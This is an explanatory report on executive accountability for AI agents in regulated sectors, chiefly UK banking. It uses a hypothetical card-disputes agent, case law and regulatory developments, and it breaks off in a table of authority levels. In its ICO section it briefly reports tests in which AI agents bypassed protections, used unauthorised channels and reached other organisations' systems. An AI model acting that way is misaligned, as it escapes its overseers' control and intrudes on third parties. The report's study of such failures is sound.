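# What leaders answer for when an AI agent works in a regulated setting: task selection, correctness and decision trails

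## AI agents, regulated settings and what it means to be accountable

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools such as databases, email or payment systems. For example, a program that looks up a bank customer's payment, works out that the refund policy covers it and sends the money is an agent, while a program that only explains the policy is not. The deployer is the organisation that uses an agent in its own work, and the provider is the organisation that built or sold it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the same two words, with longer legal definitions, and a firm that builds an agent for itself can be both.

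*The Mills Review*, published in 2026 by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, reports that financial firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. Staff could ignore a recommendation, but an AI agent can make a payment, issue a refusal or send a letter in the firm's name. The firm's leaders then answer for giving the agent that task, showing that its work is correct, and keeping records that let others reconstruct what happened.

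### One disputed payment

A hypothetical UK bank uses an AI agent to decide disputes over card payments. Its customers dispute 10,000 payments a month, each of up to £500. These and all later figures about the bank are illustrative. The bank bought the agent from a software company, which also maintains the underlying AI model, so the bank is the deployer and the software company is the provider.

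A customer writes in her bank's app that she does not recognise a £180 payment to an online electronics shop. The agent has to classify the claim as an unauthorised payment or another kind of dispute, such as a missing parcel, because the bank's legal duties differ. If the customer did not authorise the payment, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 require a UK bank to refund it by the end of the next business day, unless the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect her of fraud. A claim about a missing parcel usually goes through the card network's own dispute procedure.

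The agent then queries the transaction system and finds that somebody confirmed the payment with the correct passcode, on a phone that first appeared on the account the day before. It applies the refund rules, which the bank has written into its instructions. Under the 2017 Regulations, the recorded use of a card or code is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer consented, and the new phone suggests that a thief made the payment. So the agent instructs the payment system to credit £180 and writes to tell the customer. If the payment had come from a phone she had used for three years, the same steps might have ended in a refusal.

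After each step, the software passes the result back to the model, which generates the next step, so no programmer specified that exact sequence. The agent could have looked up her earlier disputes, asked her a question or handed the case to a member of staff. The bank could also have limited the agent to drafting a decision for somebody to approve.

At £500 a case, at most £5 million can pass through the agent in a month. A wrong payment costs the bank money, which it may notice in the accounts, but a wrong refusal costs the customer money, and the bank may not find out unless she complains.

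### How an agent differs from ordinary software and from an employee

Banks automated refunds long before they had agents, using programs that apply fixed rules. Such a program can contain a bad rule, but it applies that rule the same way every time, so an engineer who reruns the case will see the same fault. A language model instead calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks among the likely ones with some randomness, so the same claim can lead to different actions. *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure*, a sponsored article drawn from a roundtable of risk managers in June 2026, compares this with spreadsheet macros, which were also a risk to banks when badly written, but a largely predictable one.

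Small variations add up over a chain of steps. Suppose each of the five steps in the disputed payment (read, query, apply the rules, pay or refuse, write) has an independent 99% chance of going the same way on a second run. The chance that the whole run repeats is then 0.99⁵, or about 95%. Of the month's 10,000 claims, around 490 would take a different path if the bank ran them again. Many of those would still end in the same refund, but some would not, and the bank cannot tell how many from a single run of each.

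Ordinary software also stays the same until its owner changes it, whereas an agent's provider can replace the underlying model without any change to the bank's instructions. Firms often know little about what they have bought. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reported that 24% of respondents to an official survey had deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, against 77% for systems they had built themselves. Some 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts. This gap in knowledge matters because third-party systems make up 53% of the AI systems that firms rate as most important, up from 35% in 2024.

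Comparing an agent to a new member of staff helps with setting access rights, but the agent lacks an employee's motives. Participants in the same roundtable said that an employee has training, judgement and something to lose, while an agent has instructions, data access, permissions and logs. A good part of a bank's control over its staff depends on their having careers to protect and sanctions to fear, such as being struck off by a professional body. None of this applies to an agent, so the bank has to get the same control from permissions, tests and monitoring.

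Clerks and agents also differ in what they know. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, by Ruppert, an executive at FINRA, covers agents at the US brokerage firms that FINRA oversees. It notes that agents lack tacit knowledge and may lack the predictability that ordinary supervision assumes. An experienced disputes clerk may recognise from the odd wording of a claim that a fraudster is coaching the customer over the phone. If nobody wrote that down, the agent may have no instruction to look for it. A fault in the agent can also affect all 10,000 cases, whereas a clerk's bad habit affects only that clerk's share.

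Some of the AI leaders at the roundtable fairly objected that AI can also reduce risk, because people already make errors. A bank that wants to rely on this argument needs to know how often its clerks got disputes wrong, and not every bank has measured that.

### Regulated and public-facing settings

A setting is regulated when the law, or an authority acting under it, controls who may do the work or how they must do it, and can demand an explanation and impose a penalty. It is public-facing when the results reach people outside the organisation. Settings are often both, but a shop's returns agent is public-facing and only lightly regulated. An agent that helps a bank prepare its capital reports is heavily regulated but has no contact with customers.

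The disputes agent is in both positions. The bank needs authorisation to operate, and the FCA's Consumer Duty requires it to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm. In medicine, an agent that renews repeat prescriptions would be doing work that a doctor or pharmacist must be registered to do, and software that recommends treatment can itself count as a medical device. In transport, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators to take charge of journeys with no human driver, such as those in self-driving taxis. In public benefits, an agent might decide whether a claimant still qualifies for housing support. The public body using it has only the powers that statute gives it, and the claimant can usually appeal.

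In all these settings, someone outside the organisation, such as a customer, a patient's family or a tribunal, has a right to ask why a decision was made. They did not choose the agent and cannot inspect it, so the organisation has to explain the decision.

### Responsibility, accountability, liability and blame

People use these four words almost interchangeably after something goes wrong, which causes a good deal of confusion. An error at the example bank shows how they differ. Suppose the provider replaces the model one weekend, and the new version starts treating a correct passcode as proof that the customer made the payment. Over ten days the agent refuses 300 valid claims averaging £180, or £54,000 in all.

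Responsibility is the duty to do a task. The manager of the disputes team was responsible for running the agent and comparing each week's refusals with the previous week's. The provider's engineers were responsible for testing the new model and warning the bank about it. The agent carried out the steps but was not responsible for them, because only a person can hold a duty.

Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify what happened, and to face consequences if the explanation is poor. At the bank, the accountable executive is the chief operating officer, who approved the agent's use. She read none of the 300 claims, but she still has to tell the board and the regulator why the agent had authority to refuse claims alone and what checks she had put in place. She can delegate the weekly comparison to the disputes manager, but not the duty to explain. *FCA sets out expectations for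 agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA took the same position in its November 2026 guidance on agents. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether the firm built the system or bought it.

Legal liability is the obligation to compensate. Here the bank owes the customers their £54,000, and perhaps compensation for the inconvenience. The customers need not work out whether the model, the instructions or the manager was at fault. The bank may try to recover the money from the provider, and how much it recovers depends on the contract. A global survey that the law firm Burges Salmon summarised in *An eye on AI in financial services* found significant and unresolved friction between financial firms and their vendors over accountability, even though the established regulatory standard holds the firms accountable.

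Blame is a judgement about who deserves reproach, which people make in newspapers, in meetings and sometimes in court. No procedure guarantees that the person they blame had any control. At the bank, they might blame the junior reviewer who glanced at forty of the refusal letters and let them go out, or they might blame "the AI". Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that the word "autonomous" makes it too easy to blame the AI. Engineers use the word to mean that a system works without a prompt at each step, while philosophers after Kant use it to mean the capacity to give oneself moral law, which no current AI system has. Saying that an agent acted autonomously therefore sounds like an explanation, but it doesn't identify the people who defined the agent's permissions, designed its training and authorised its use.

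The four can fall on different parties, as happened after a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, whose task was to watch the road, was looking at her phone. Uber settled with the family within weeks. It also had to account for the test programme to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator. The board gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk and its poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

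Vasquez did fail at her task. But other people at Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer drove. Vasquez had the least say over how the system worked, yet she faced the heaviest personal consequence. Participants in the 2026 roundtable saw the same danger in banks. They thought that forcing accountability onto a single owner often puts it on those least able to control the outcome. The remedy is to decide before launch who holds which duty, and to give the accountable person the power to change or stop the agent.

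### Task, correctness and record

The chief operating officer's explanation to the regulator would have to cover task selection, correctness and decision trails, and she could not prepare the three separately.

If a bank executive reports that an AI agent decided 98% of disputes correctly, the regulator will ask what counted as correct. The agent may have followed a bank policy that fell short of the law. It may also have scored well overall because most claims are easy, but done badly on those involving theft. Unless somebody wrote down the standard beforehand, the bank can define "correct" in whatever way suits it.

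A bank needs records to check whether a decision was correct, and it needs them more with an agent than with older software. When a customer complains six months later, the bank cannot find out what happened by running her claim again, because the model may have changed and even the same model might act differently. The bank therefore has to record at the time what the agent read, which version was running and what it did. It also needs a standard for correct decisions, because without one it cannot identify which refusals were errors, even with a complete log of 10,000 decisions.

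If an organisation should not have automated a task, clear criteria and good records do not fix that mistake. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows this, although it contained no AI model. From 2015 the government calculated welfare debts by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year and comparing the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Even when the arithmetic was right and the letters were on file, a debt could have no legal basis, because an average does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The government conceded this in court in 2019, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

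The choice of task depends in turn on correctness and decision trails. The bank can check a refund decision against device records and delivery addresses. It has much less evidence for judging whether a relative pressured the customer into paying. If a leader cannot say how anyone would find out that the agent was wrong about a kind of case, they have a strong reason to keep those cases with people.

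### How widely regulated firms use agents

The best recent figures for the UK come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA and published on 26 October. It drew responses from 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full version with detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for those 105:

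| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Have agents deployed | 80% |
| Plan to introduce them within 12 months | 14% |
| Use agents to support decisions | 80% |
| Use agents that execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Use agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Use agents with broad autonomy | 2% |

The headline figure of 80% is therefore a poor measure of how much work firms have handed over to agents. The most common types were agents for office productivity and for coding. Only 16% of firms used agents for automated communication with customers, or 34% including uses planned for the coming year. On the same basis, no more than 9% used them for any one sensitive activity, such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. The example bank's agent does two of those things, so it would belong to a small minority.

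The two regulators present the survey as evidence about the firms that took part, not the whole sector, and firms with more to report may have been more willing to complete the long version. Still, the pattern in the euro area looks similar. Nearly nine in ten significant banks there use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said that most current uses involve limited autonomy, but that agents are beginning to take on more discretion, for example in trading strategies.

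Controls appear to lag behind policy. DIGIT reported that 94% of the firms that completed the UK survey in full had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems.

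## Who answers for the agent: the organisation and its named executives

An AI agent is not a legal person in the UK, the EU or the US, so nobody can sue it, fine it or call it as a witness. The organisation that uses it answers instead, and in some regulated sectors a named executive does too.

### An airline and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded a customer C$812. Lawyers well outside Canada cite the decision because the airline tried to avoid liability for information the customer got from its own software.

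Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to another page on the airline's website, where the policy excluded claims made after the journey.

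Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare was about C$380 each way. Moffatt then bought two full-price tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the discount on 17 November. Months of emails followed, and in February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would look at updating it. The airline offered a C$200 coupon but no refund.

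Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and that its contract terms ruled out the claim. It also argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it, whether on a fixed page or in a chat.

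Rivers then applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, the statement was misleading, the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. The airline said Moffatt could have found the right rule through the link, but it could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. It also did not produce the contract terms it relied on. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

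The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada argued its case poorly. Its main defence would probably have failed for a human employee too, since companies are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers at work. But Rivers asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. An airline that had tested its chatbot against its own refund policy and kept the results could have offered them as evidence of that care.

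The example bank would have a weaker defence, because its duty to refund an unauthorised payment does not depend on how careful it was. It would owe its customers the £54,000 from the 300 wrongful refusals even if it had tested the agent thoroughly. Evidence of care would still matter to the regulator, and most of all to the executive who approved the agent.

### Autonomy as an excuse

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took a similar view of agents on 8 October 2026. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said AI agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the ICO had been asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed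 protections, used unauthorised channels and reached other organisations' systems.

Nevinson was therefore talking mainly about developers, though Hodge (2026), in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, read his warning as covering any company that uses AI with personal data. Nevinson was not announcing a penalty, and Neely (2026) points out in *AI agents*, a consultant's commentary on the statement, that the ICO had found nobody in breach. The ICO opened a six-week call for evidence to shape guidance and a statutory code, so its detailed position on agents is unfinished.

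That reading fits the ICO's earlier report on agents, published in January 2026, which described compliance with data protection law as a minimum threshold for both developers and deployers. The law firm A&O Shearman's commentary on that report, *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*, warns that agents will also raise problems of liability and contract law.

UK data protection law puts most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For card disputes, that is the bank. Suppose the agent, while checking a £180 payment, reads two years of a customer's pharmacy purchases and mentions them in its letter to her. Although no one at the bank asked for that, someone there gave the agent access to the full transaction history when it needed perhaps 90 days.

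### What a supplier contract can and cannot do

The example bank bought its agent, and a contract can make the provider bear some of the cost of the agent's mistakes. Suppose the provider promised 30 days' notice of any change to the model and capped its liability at £40,000 a year. If it then replaced the model without notice and the agent refused 300 valid claims, the bank would pay its customers £54,000, recover £40,000 from the provider and bear the other £14,000 itself.

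But the contract binds only the two companies that signed it. It doesn't oblige the customer or the FCA to look to the software company for her £180. Under the FCA's outsourcing rules, a firm that hands an important function to a supplier remains fully responsible for its regulatory obligations. The law firm Herrington Carmichael advises firms that rely on third-party AI to comply with those rules and with the separate rules on operational resilience, a firm's ability to keep important services running through a disruption. The FCA also forbids firms to insure themselves against its fines.

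The most useful clauses are therefore often those that help the bank do its own job. It needs advance notice of model changes, a chance to test the new version, access to the provider's logs and help during an investigation. Without these, the bank can sue after a failure but may not be able to prevent or explain one.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

In the EU, the AI Act gives the provider its own legal duties, so a deployer does not have to negotiate for all of this. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which the Act defines mostly by their use, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits or selecting job applicants.

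| Matter | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer of a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Safety before use | Manages risks, tests the system and completes a conformity assessment | Follows the provider's instructions for use |
| Data | Controls the quality of training and test data | Ensures that the input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns competent, trained people with authority to intervene |
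| Problems in use | Corrects the system and reports serious incidents | Monitors the system, suspends it if it presents a risk, and tells the provider and the authorities |

Providers and deployers must also keep logs. A deployer can take on the provider's duties by changing what the system is used for. If a bank buys a general office agent and uses it to score loan applicants, the Act treats the bank as the provider because it has turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one.

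The disputes agent is probably not high-risk, since the Act's list covers creditworthiness but not card payment disputes. An agent that decides claims for housing support would be high-risk. A UK bank can come under the Act if its agent's output affects people in the EU, for example when the agent decides disputes for customers in Dublin.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, postponed them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Other parts of the Act already apply. Since 2 August 2026, for instance, providers have had to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are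 dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.

A provider or deployer that breaks these duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not require either to name an executive who answers for the system, but UK financial regulation does.

### How the UK regime reaches an individual

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime grew out of the 2008 banking crisis. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that top bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The regime has covered banks since 2016 and most other FCA-regulated firms since 2019. For banks, the FCA runs the regime with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

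Before the executive takes up the job, a regulator must approve her for a defined role, called a senior management function. Each function has a number, such as SMF4 for the chief risk officer. Her application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business she will manage. The bank also keeps a map of how its senior managers' statements fit together, so that every activity has an owner.

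If the bank later breaks a rule, she may face action under the duty of responsibility. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires the regulator to prove that:

- the bank breached a regulatory requirement;
- she was responsible at the time for managing the activity in which the breach occurred;
- she did not take the steps to prevent or stop it that one could reasonably expect of a person in her position.

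Parliament legislated to make senior bankers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the requirement in 2016 before it took effect. So a breach by the bank does not by itself make the executive guilty of anything.

The regulators can also act under their conduct rules. An article by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard on AI and individual accountability explains that these rules require a senior manager to take reasonable steps to ensure that her part of the business is under effective control and complies with regulation. Where the Consumer Duty applies, she must also act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The penalties include a public reprimand, a ban from the industry and a fine, which the FCA forbids the firm to pay for her.

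### Which senior manager answers for the disputes agent

There is no senior management function for AI, and the FCA and the PRA told Parliament's Treasury Committee that they saw no need for one. According to Addleshaw Goddard, attention will usually fall on the holder of SMF24, the chief operations function, because that person normally runs the firm's technology. The chief risk officer answers for the firm's overall system of risk controls. Each senior manager also answers for what AI does in their own area, and Addleshaw Goddard doubts that one could avoid responsibility by pointing to the heads of technology and risk.

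At the example bank, the chief operating officer holds SMF24, the disputes team reports to her, and she approved the agent's use. She is the accountable executive whichever of these facts the regulator starts from.

Many banks divide these responsibilities between executives. If the disputes team belonged to the head of retail banking, he would answer for whether customers got the refunds they were due, while the chief operating officer would answer for the technology and its supplier. They could both miss the faulty model update, because he might assume that her engineers test new versions and she might assume that his team would notice a jump in refusals. The bank can prevent this by adding approval of changes to the agent to one person's statement of responsibilities before launch.

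Somebody also has to know that the agent exists. Addleshaw Goddard advises senior managers to map where their own business areas use AI, and Neely urges boards to name an accountable owner for every agent without waiting for new law. The usual tool is an inventory, a list of all the agents in use and the people who answer for them. The disputes agent's entry might look like this (the details are illustrative):

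| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide card disputes of up to £500 |
| Accountable executive | Chief operating officer (SMF24) |
| Day-to-day owner | Manager of the disputes team |
| Provider and version | Supplier's name, model version, date of last change |
| Permitted without approval | Refund, refuse, write to the customer |
| People who can stop it | Chief operating officer, disputes manager, duty manager out of hours |
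| Last approval | Date, approver and conditions |

Inventories go out of date quickly. A supplier may add an agent to software that the bank already uses, an employee may build one in an afternoon, or an agent's owner may change jobs. An inventory compiled once a year for an audit will miss many of these changes, so the bank needs to tie entries to a step that people cannot skip, such as granting an agent access to customer data.

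Some other sectors also name individuals. An airline must have an accountable manager, and an English hospital that introduces health software must appoint a clinician as its clinical safety officer. Few have a legal test of personal conduct as developed as the one in UK finance.

### What reasonable steps look like

The FCA judges a senior manager by what a competent person in her role would have done at the time, given what she knew or should have known. It looks at how she delegated, how she supervised the people she delegated to, and how quickly she acted once a problem appeared.

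Addleshaw Goddard derives steps for AI from earlier enforcement cases about computer systems. It says senior managers should consider carefully what the tool is for, understand what it depends on, examine how the firm prepared and tested it, take care over its approval and monitor how it performs in use.

TSB's change of computer platform in 2018 shows how regulators can penalise both a firm and an executive when a supplier's work goes wrong. The bank relied on a sister company to build and run the new platform, and when it moved customers' data across that April, many customers could not get into their accounts. The FCA and the PRA fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, because he had accepted the supplier's assurances that it was ready without obtaining enough evidence. The case did not involve AI, but the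 lesson applies to the many firms that rely on vendors' assurances about their AI.

If the FCA investigated the example bank's 300 wrongful refusals, it would first have to prove a breach, perhaps of the Consumer Duty's requirement to avoid foreseeable harm. Providers change their models often, so the bank would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a faulty update. The chief operating officer's statement of responsibilities would settle whether she was responsible for the area where the breach occurred. Most of the argument would be about whether she took reasonable steps to prevent it.

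If the agent normally refuses 20% of claims, it refuses about 470 a week. The faulty version added 30 a day, so the first weekly comparison would have shown about 680. If the disputes manager had stopped the agent that day, it would have wrongly refused 210 claims instead of 300. Since it ran for ten days, either nobody made the comparison or nobody acted on it. The executive is in a strong position if she had set up that check, confirmed that it took place and given the manager authority to stop the agent, but in a weak one if she first heard of the check from the investigator. An investigator would also ask why the new version did not have to pass a test on old claims before it reached customers, since that might have caught the fault.

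### The dispute over the standard in 2026

The dispute over whether all this gives senior managers enough guidance lasted throughout 2026. On 20 January the Treasury Committee reported that the FCA and the PRA were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI in finance. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on consumer protection and on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. The committee had heard that some managers struggled to assess opaque tools. Addleshaw Goddard reads the evidence as also saying that worry about personal liability might be holding back adoption. Eight days after the committee's report, Davidson (2026), in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*, reported that legal experts were pressing the regulator to close the gaps.

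HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some in the industry think it unduly burdensome to hold senior managers accountable for systems they do not fully understand. The FCA considers it reasonable to expect senior managers to understand them. How reasonable that is depends largely on what "understand" means. No executive can trace how a language model arrives at a sentence, and its developers can do so only in part. But the chief operating officer can understand what the agent is allowed to do, how often it makes mistakes, which customers those mistakes harm and how to switch it off.

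Addleshaw Goddard describes a harder case, in which a senior manager approves a tool that tested well, despite advice that it may behave unexpectedly in ways nobody can yet fix. She puts imperfect safeguards in place. Average waiting times fall from a month to two days, and 95% of customers get the same result as before, but faster. In the other 5% of cases, the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard believes there are strong arguments that she is not personally culpable, but considers the matter arguable under the present regime.

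The example tests the standard fairly but leaves out facts that would probably decide the case. At the example bank, 5% would mean 500 customers a month. If she learned of the failures in the first week and withdrew the tool, she has a good defence. If the tool was still running in the sixth month, the advice she received beforehand would count against her. It also matters whether the 5% were a random selection or mostly, say, elderly victims of fraud, who would have been under-represented in a test on typical claims.

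The regulators did not respond with new rules. Their shared position, according to another Addleshaw Goddard briefing, is that the Consumer Duty, the senior managers regime and the rules on outsourcing and resilience already cover AI. The accountancy firm Buzzacott reports in *AI in asset management* that the FCA reaffirmed this in June. A week after the committee's report, the FCA had also launched the Mills Review to examine how AI would change retail finance in the longer term. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) covered the review's publication in July in the context of MPs' criticism.

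The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement drawn from its supervision of firms and its testing programmes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a reprint of a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says the guidance covers three subjects: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations.

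David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that lawyers had warned the FCA was ready to act on failings it had detected at more than 200 firms. If both are right, managers could face enforcement under a standard that their advisers cannot state with confidence.

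On 24 November the FCA addressed agents specifically in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the document mainly reminded financial firms of their existing obligations. The message for technology providers was new. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that they could themselves come under financial regulation as their products become able to arrange borrowing, make payments or take investment decisions for consumers. Albu adds that some products may need authorisation at launch, while others may come to need it as they change.

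A provider that needs authorisation would have its own senior managers and statements of responsibilities. The FCA could then question a second set of people after a failure, but the bank would still have its duties to its customers. O'Hanlon (2026) reported at the end of November, in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, that the FCA also expects agents to work within clear limits that protect consumers.

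Rundle's complaint is stronger for hard cases than for ordinary ones. A manager who cannot say what the agent does, has seen no test results and receives no regular figures has not taken reasonable steps, and she needs no more guidance to know that. It is much less clear how many errors she may accept from an agent that performs better than the clerks it replaced. The FCA could hardly publish a single figure, because an error rate that is acceptable for sorting post would be too high for refusing refunds to fraud victims, but it could publish worked examples that include numbers.

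### A much higher bar in Delaware

More than half of large US listed companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed a duty of oversight for directors. Shareholders enforce it by suing on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, which involved a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over unlawful payments to doctors, the court accepted that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings legal problems to their attention. It also called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

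Shareholders can succeed by showing either that the directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or that the directors had one and consciously ignored its reports. In both cases shareholders must prove bad faith, and even serious carelessness is not enough.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders of Blue Bell Creameries pursue a claim that its board had failed in its duty of oversight. Listeria in the company's ice cream had killed three people in 2015. Blue Bell made only ice cream, yet the shareholders alleged that its board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and had no procedure for managers to report problems. The parties later settled for $60 million. In 2023, a lower court held in a case about McDonald's that officers also owe a duty of oversight, generally limited to their own area. Shareholders had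 accused the company's global head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court later dismissed the whole case, including the claim against him, because the board was capable of deciding for itself whether to sue.

Judges dismiss most of these claims before the shareholders can question anyone, and the few that survive usually settle. Courts have also been reluctant to extend the duty from breaches of law to ordinary business risks. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim against the directors of the software company SolarWinds over a major cyberattack, partly because the shareholders had not shown that the company broke any law.

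If the example bank were a Delaware company, its directors would face little legal risk from 300 wrongful refusals, even if they had largely ignored the agent. A UK regulator could fine the chief operating officer for the same inattention, because it only has to prove that she did not take reasonable steps. The directors' duty under Delaware law would matter more if an agent ran a central part of the business, its failures broke the law on a large scale, and the board had never asked for a report.

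### Can anyone fairly answer for behaviour they could not foresee?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we can justly blame a person for what a machine does only if that person knows how it will behave and can control it. A machine that learns from experience keeps changing after it leaves the factory, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. It would therefore be unjust to blame either of them, and pointless to blame the machine. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

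The disputes agent does not learn between updates, but the objection still applies to it. It handles claims worded in ways nobody anticipated, and it may handle the same claim differently on a second run. The chief operating officer cannot know in advance that it will refuse a particular customer on a given day.

She can answer for the agent without knowing that. If tests show that it gets 2% of claims wrong, she can expect about 200 errors a month and decide whether the bank has a way to find and correct them. She chose the task, the £500 limit and the launch date, and she let the agent refuse claims without approval. The law has long worked this way. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in and was severely burned in an explosion that nobody could have predicted. The House of Lords held that the unpredictability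 of the explosion did not matter, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them.

This reply doesn't settle every case. Suppose customers start using their own AI agents to pursue disputes, and a pattern develops in which those agents withdraw valid claims after exchanges with the bank's agent. If the bank had tested for the problems a competent firm would think of, found this one within days and paid everyone back, it would be hard to say that anyone at the bank deserved blame. Matthias is right about that much. The bank would still have to make good its customers' losses, and the chief operating officer would still have to explain what happened. She also couldn't use the same excuse again, because she would now know that it could happen.

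### Scapegoats and over-caution

An executive named in advance can be held responsible for other people's decisions. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the human who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. She was thinking mainly of operators such as pilots, but the term can also apply to executives. A chief executive might set a target of halving the cost of disputes and refuse to fund testing, while the inventory names the chief operating officer as the person responsible. The UK regime offers some protection, since regulators can also look at the chief executive's statement of responsibilities. Before accepting the role, the chief operating officer can protect herself by asking whether she can delay the launch, pay for the checks and switch the agent off, because the bank should name someone who has those powers.

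Fear of blame can also make executives too careful. The chief operating officer might lose her career over a bad agent, but she gains little if customers get their refunds a month sooner. She may therefore reject an agent that would make fewer mistakes than the clerks. That decision also harms customers, though nobody will investigate it.

Or she may approve the agent and add checks that protect her more than they protect customers. Suppose she requires two reviewers to split and approve all 10,000 decisions a month. Each would handle about 250 per working day, with less than two minutes per case, which is too little time to reopen the device records and question the agent's reasoning. The reviewers would approve nearly everything, and the records would show that they had approved the agent's errors.

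The regulator must prove its case and judge it without hindsight, which should limit this kind of caution if executives believe the regulator will do so. The FCA could publish anonymised accounts of cases in which an agent failed but the regulator decided that the senior manager had done enough. Its enforcement notices mostly concern managers who fell short, so they rarely show which steps would have been sufficient.

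## Choosing which tasks to give the agent

An executive needs a way of choosing an agent's tasks that she can later explain to a regulator. She can start by checking what the law forbids or allows only under certain conditions. Next she works out what would happen if the agent made an error, and looks for evidence that agents can handle this kind of work. If she decides to assign the task, she gives the agent only the authority it needs to be useful. She records her decision whether or not she assigns the task.

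She should do this for each action, because "deciding card disputes" covers several. Looking up a payment, refunding £180 and refusing a claim need different levels of caution, even though the same agent does all three.

### Four levels of authority

An authority level sets how far the agent may go alone.

| Authority level | What the agent may do | In a card dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up information and report it | Summarise the payment and device records for a clerk |
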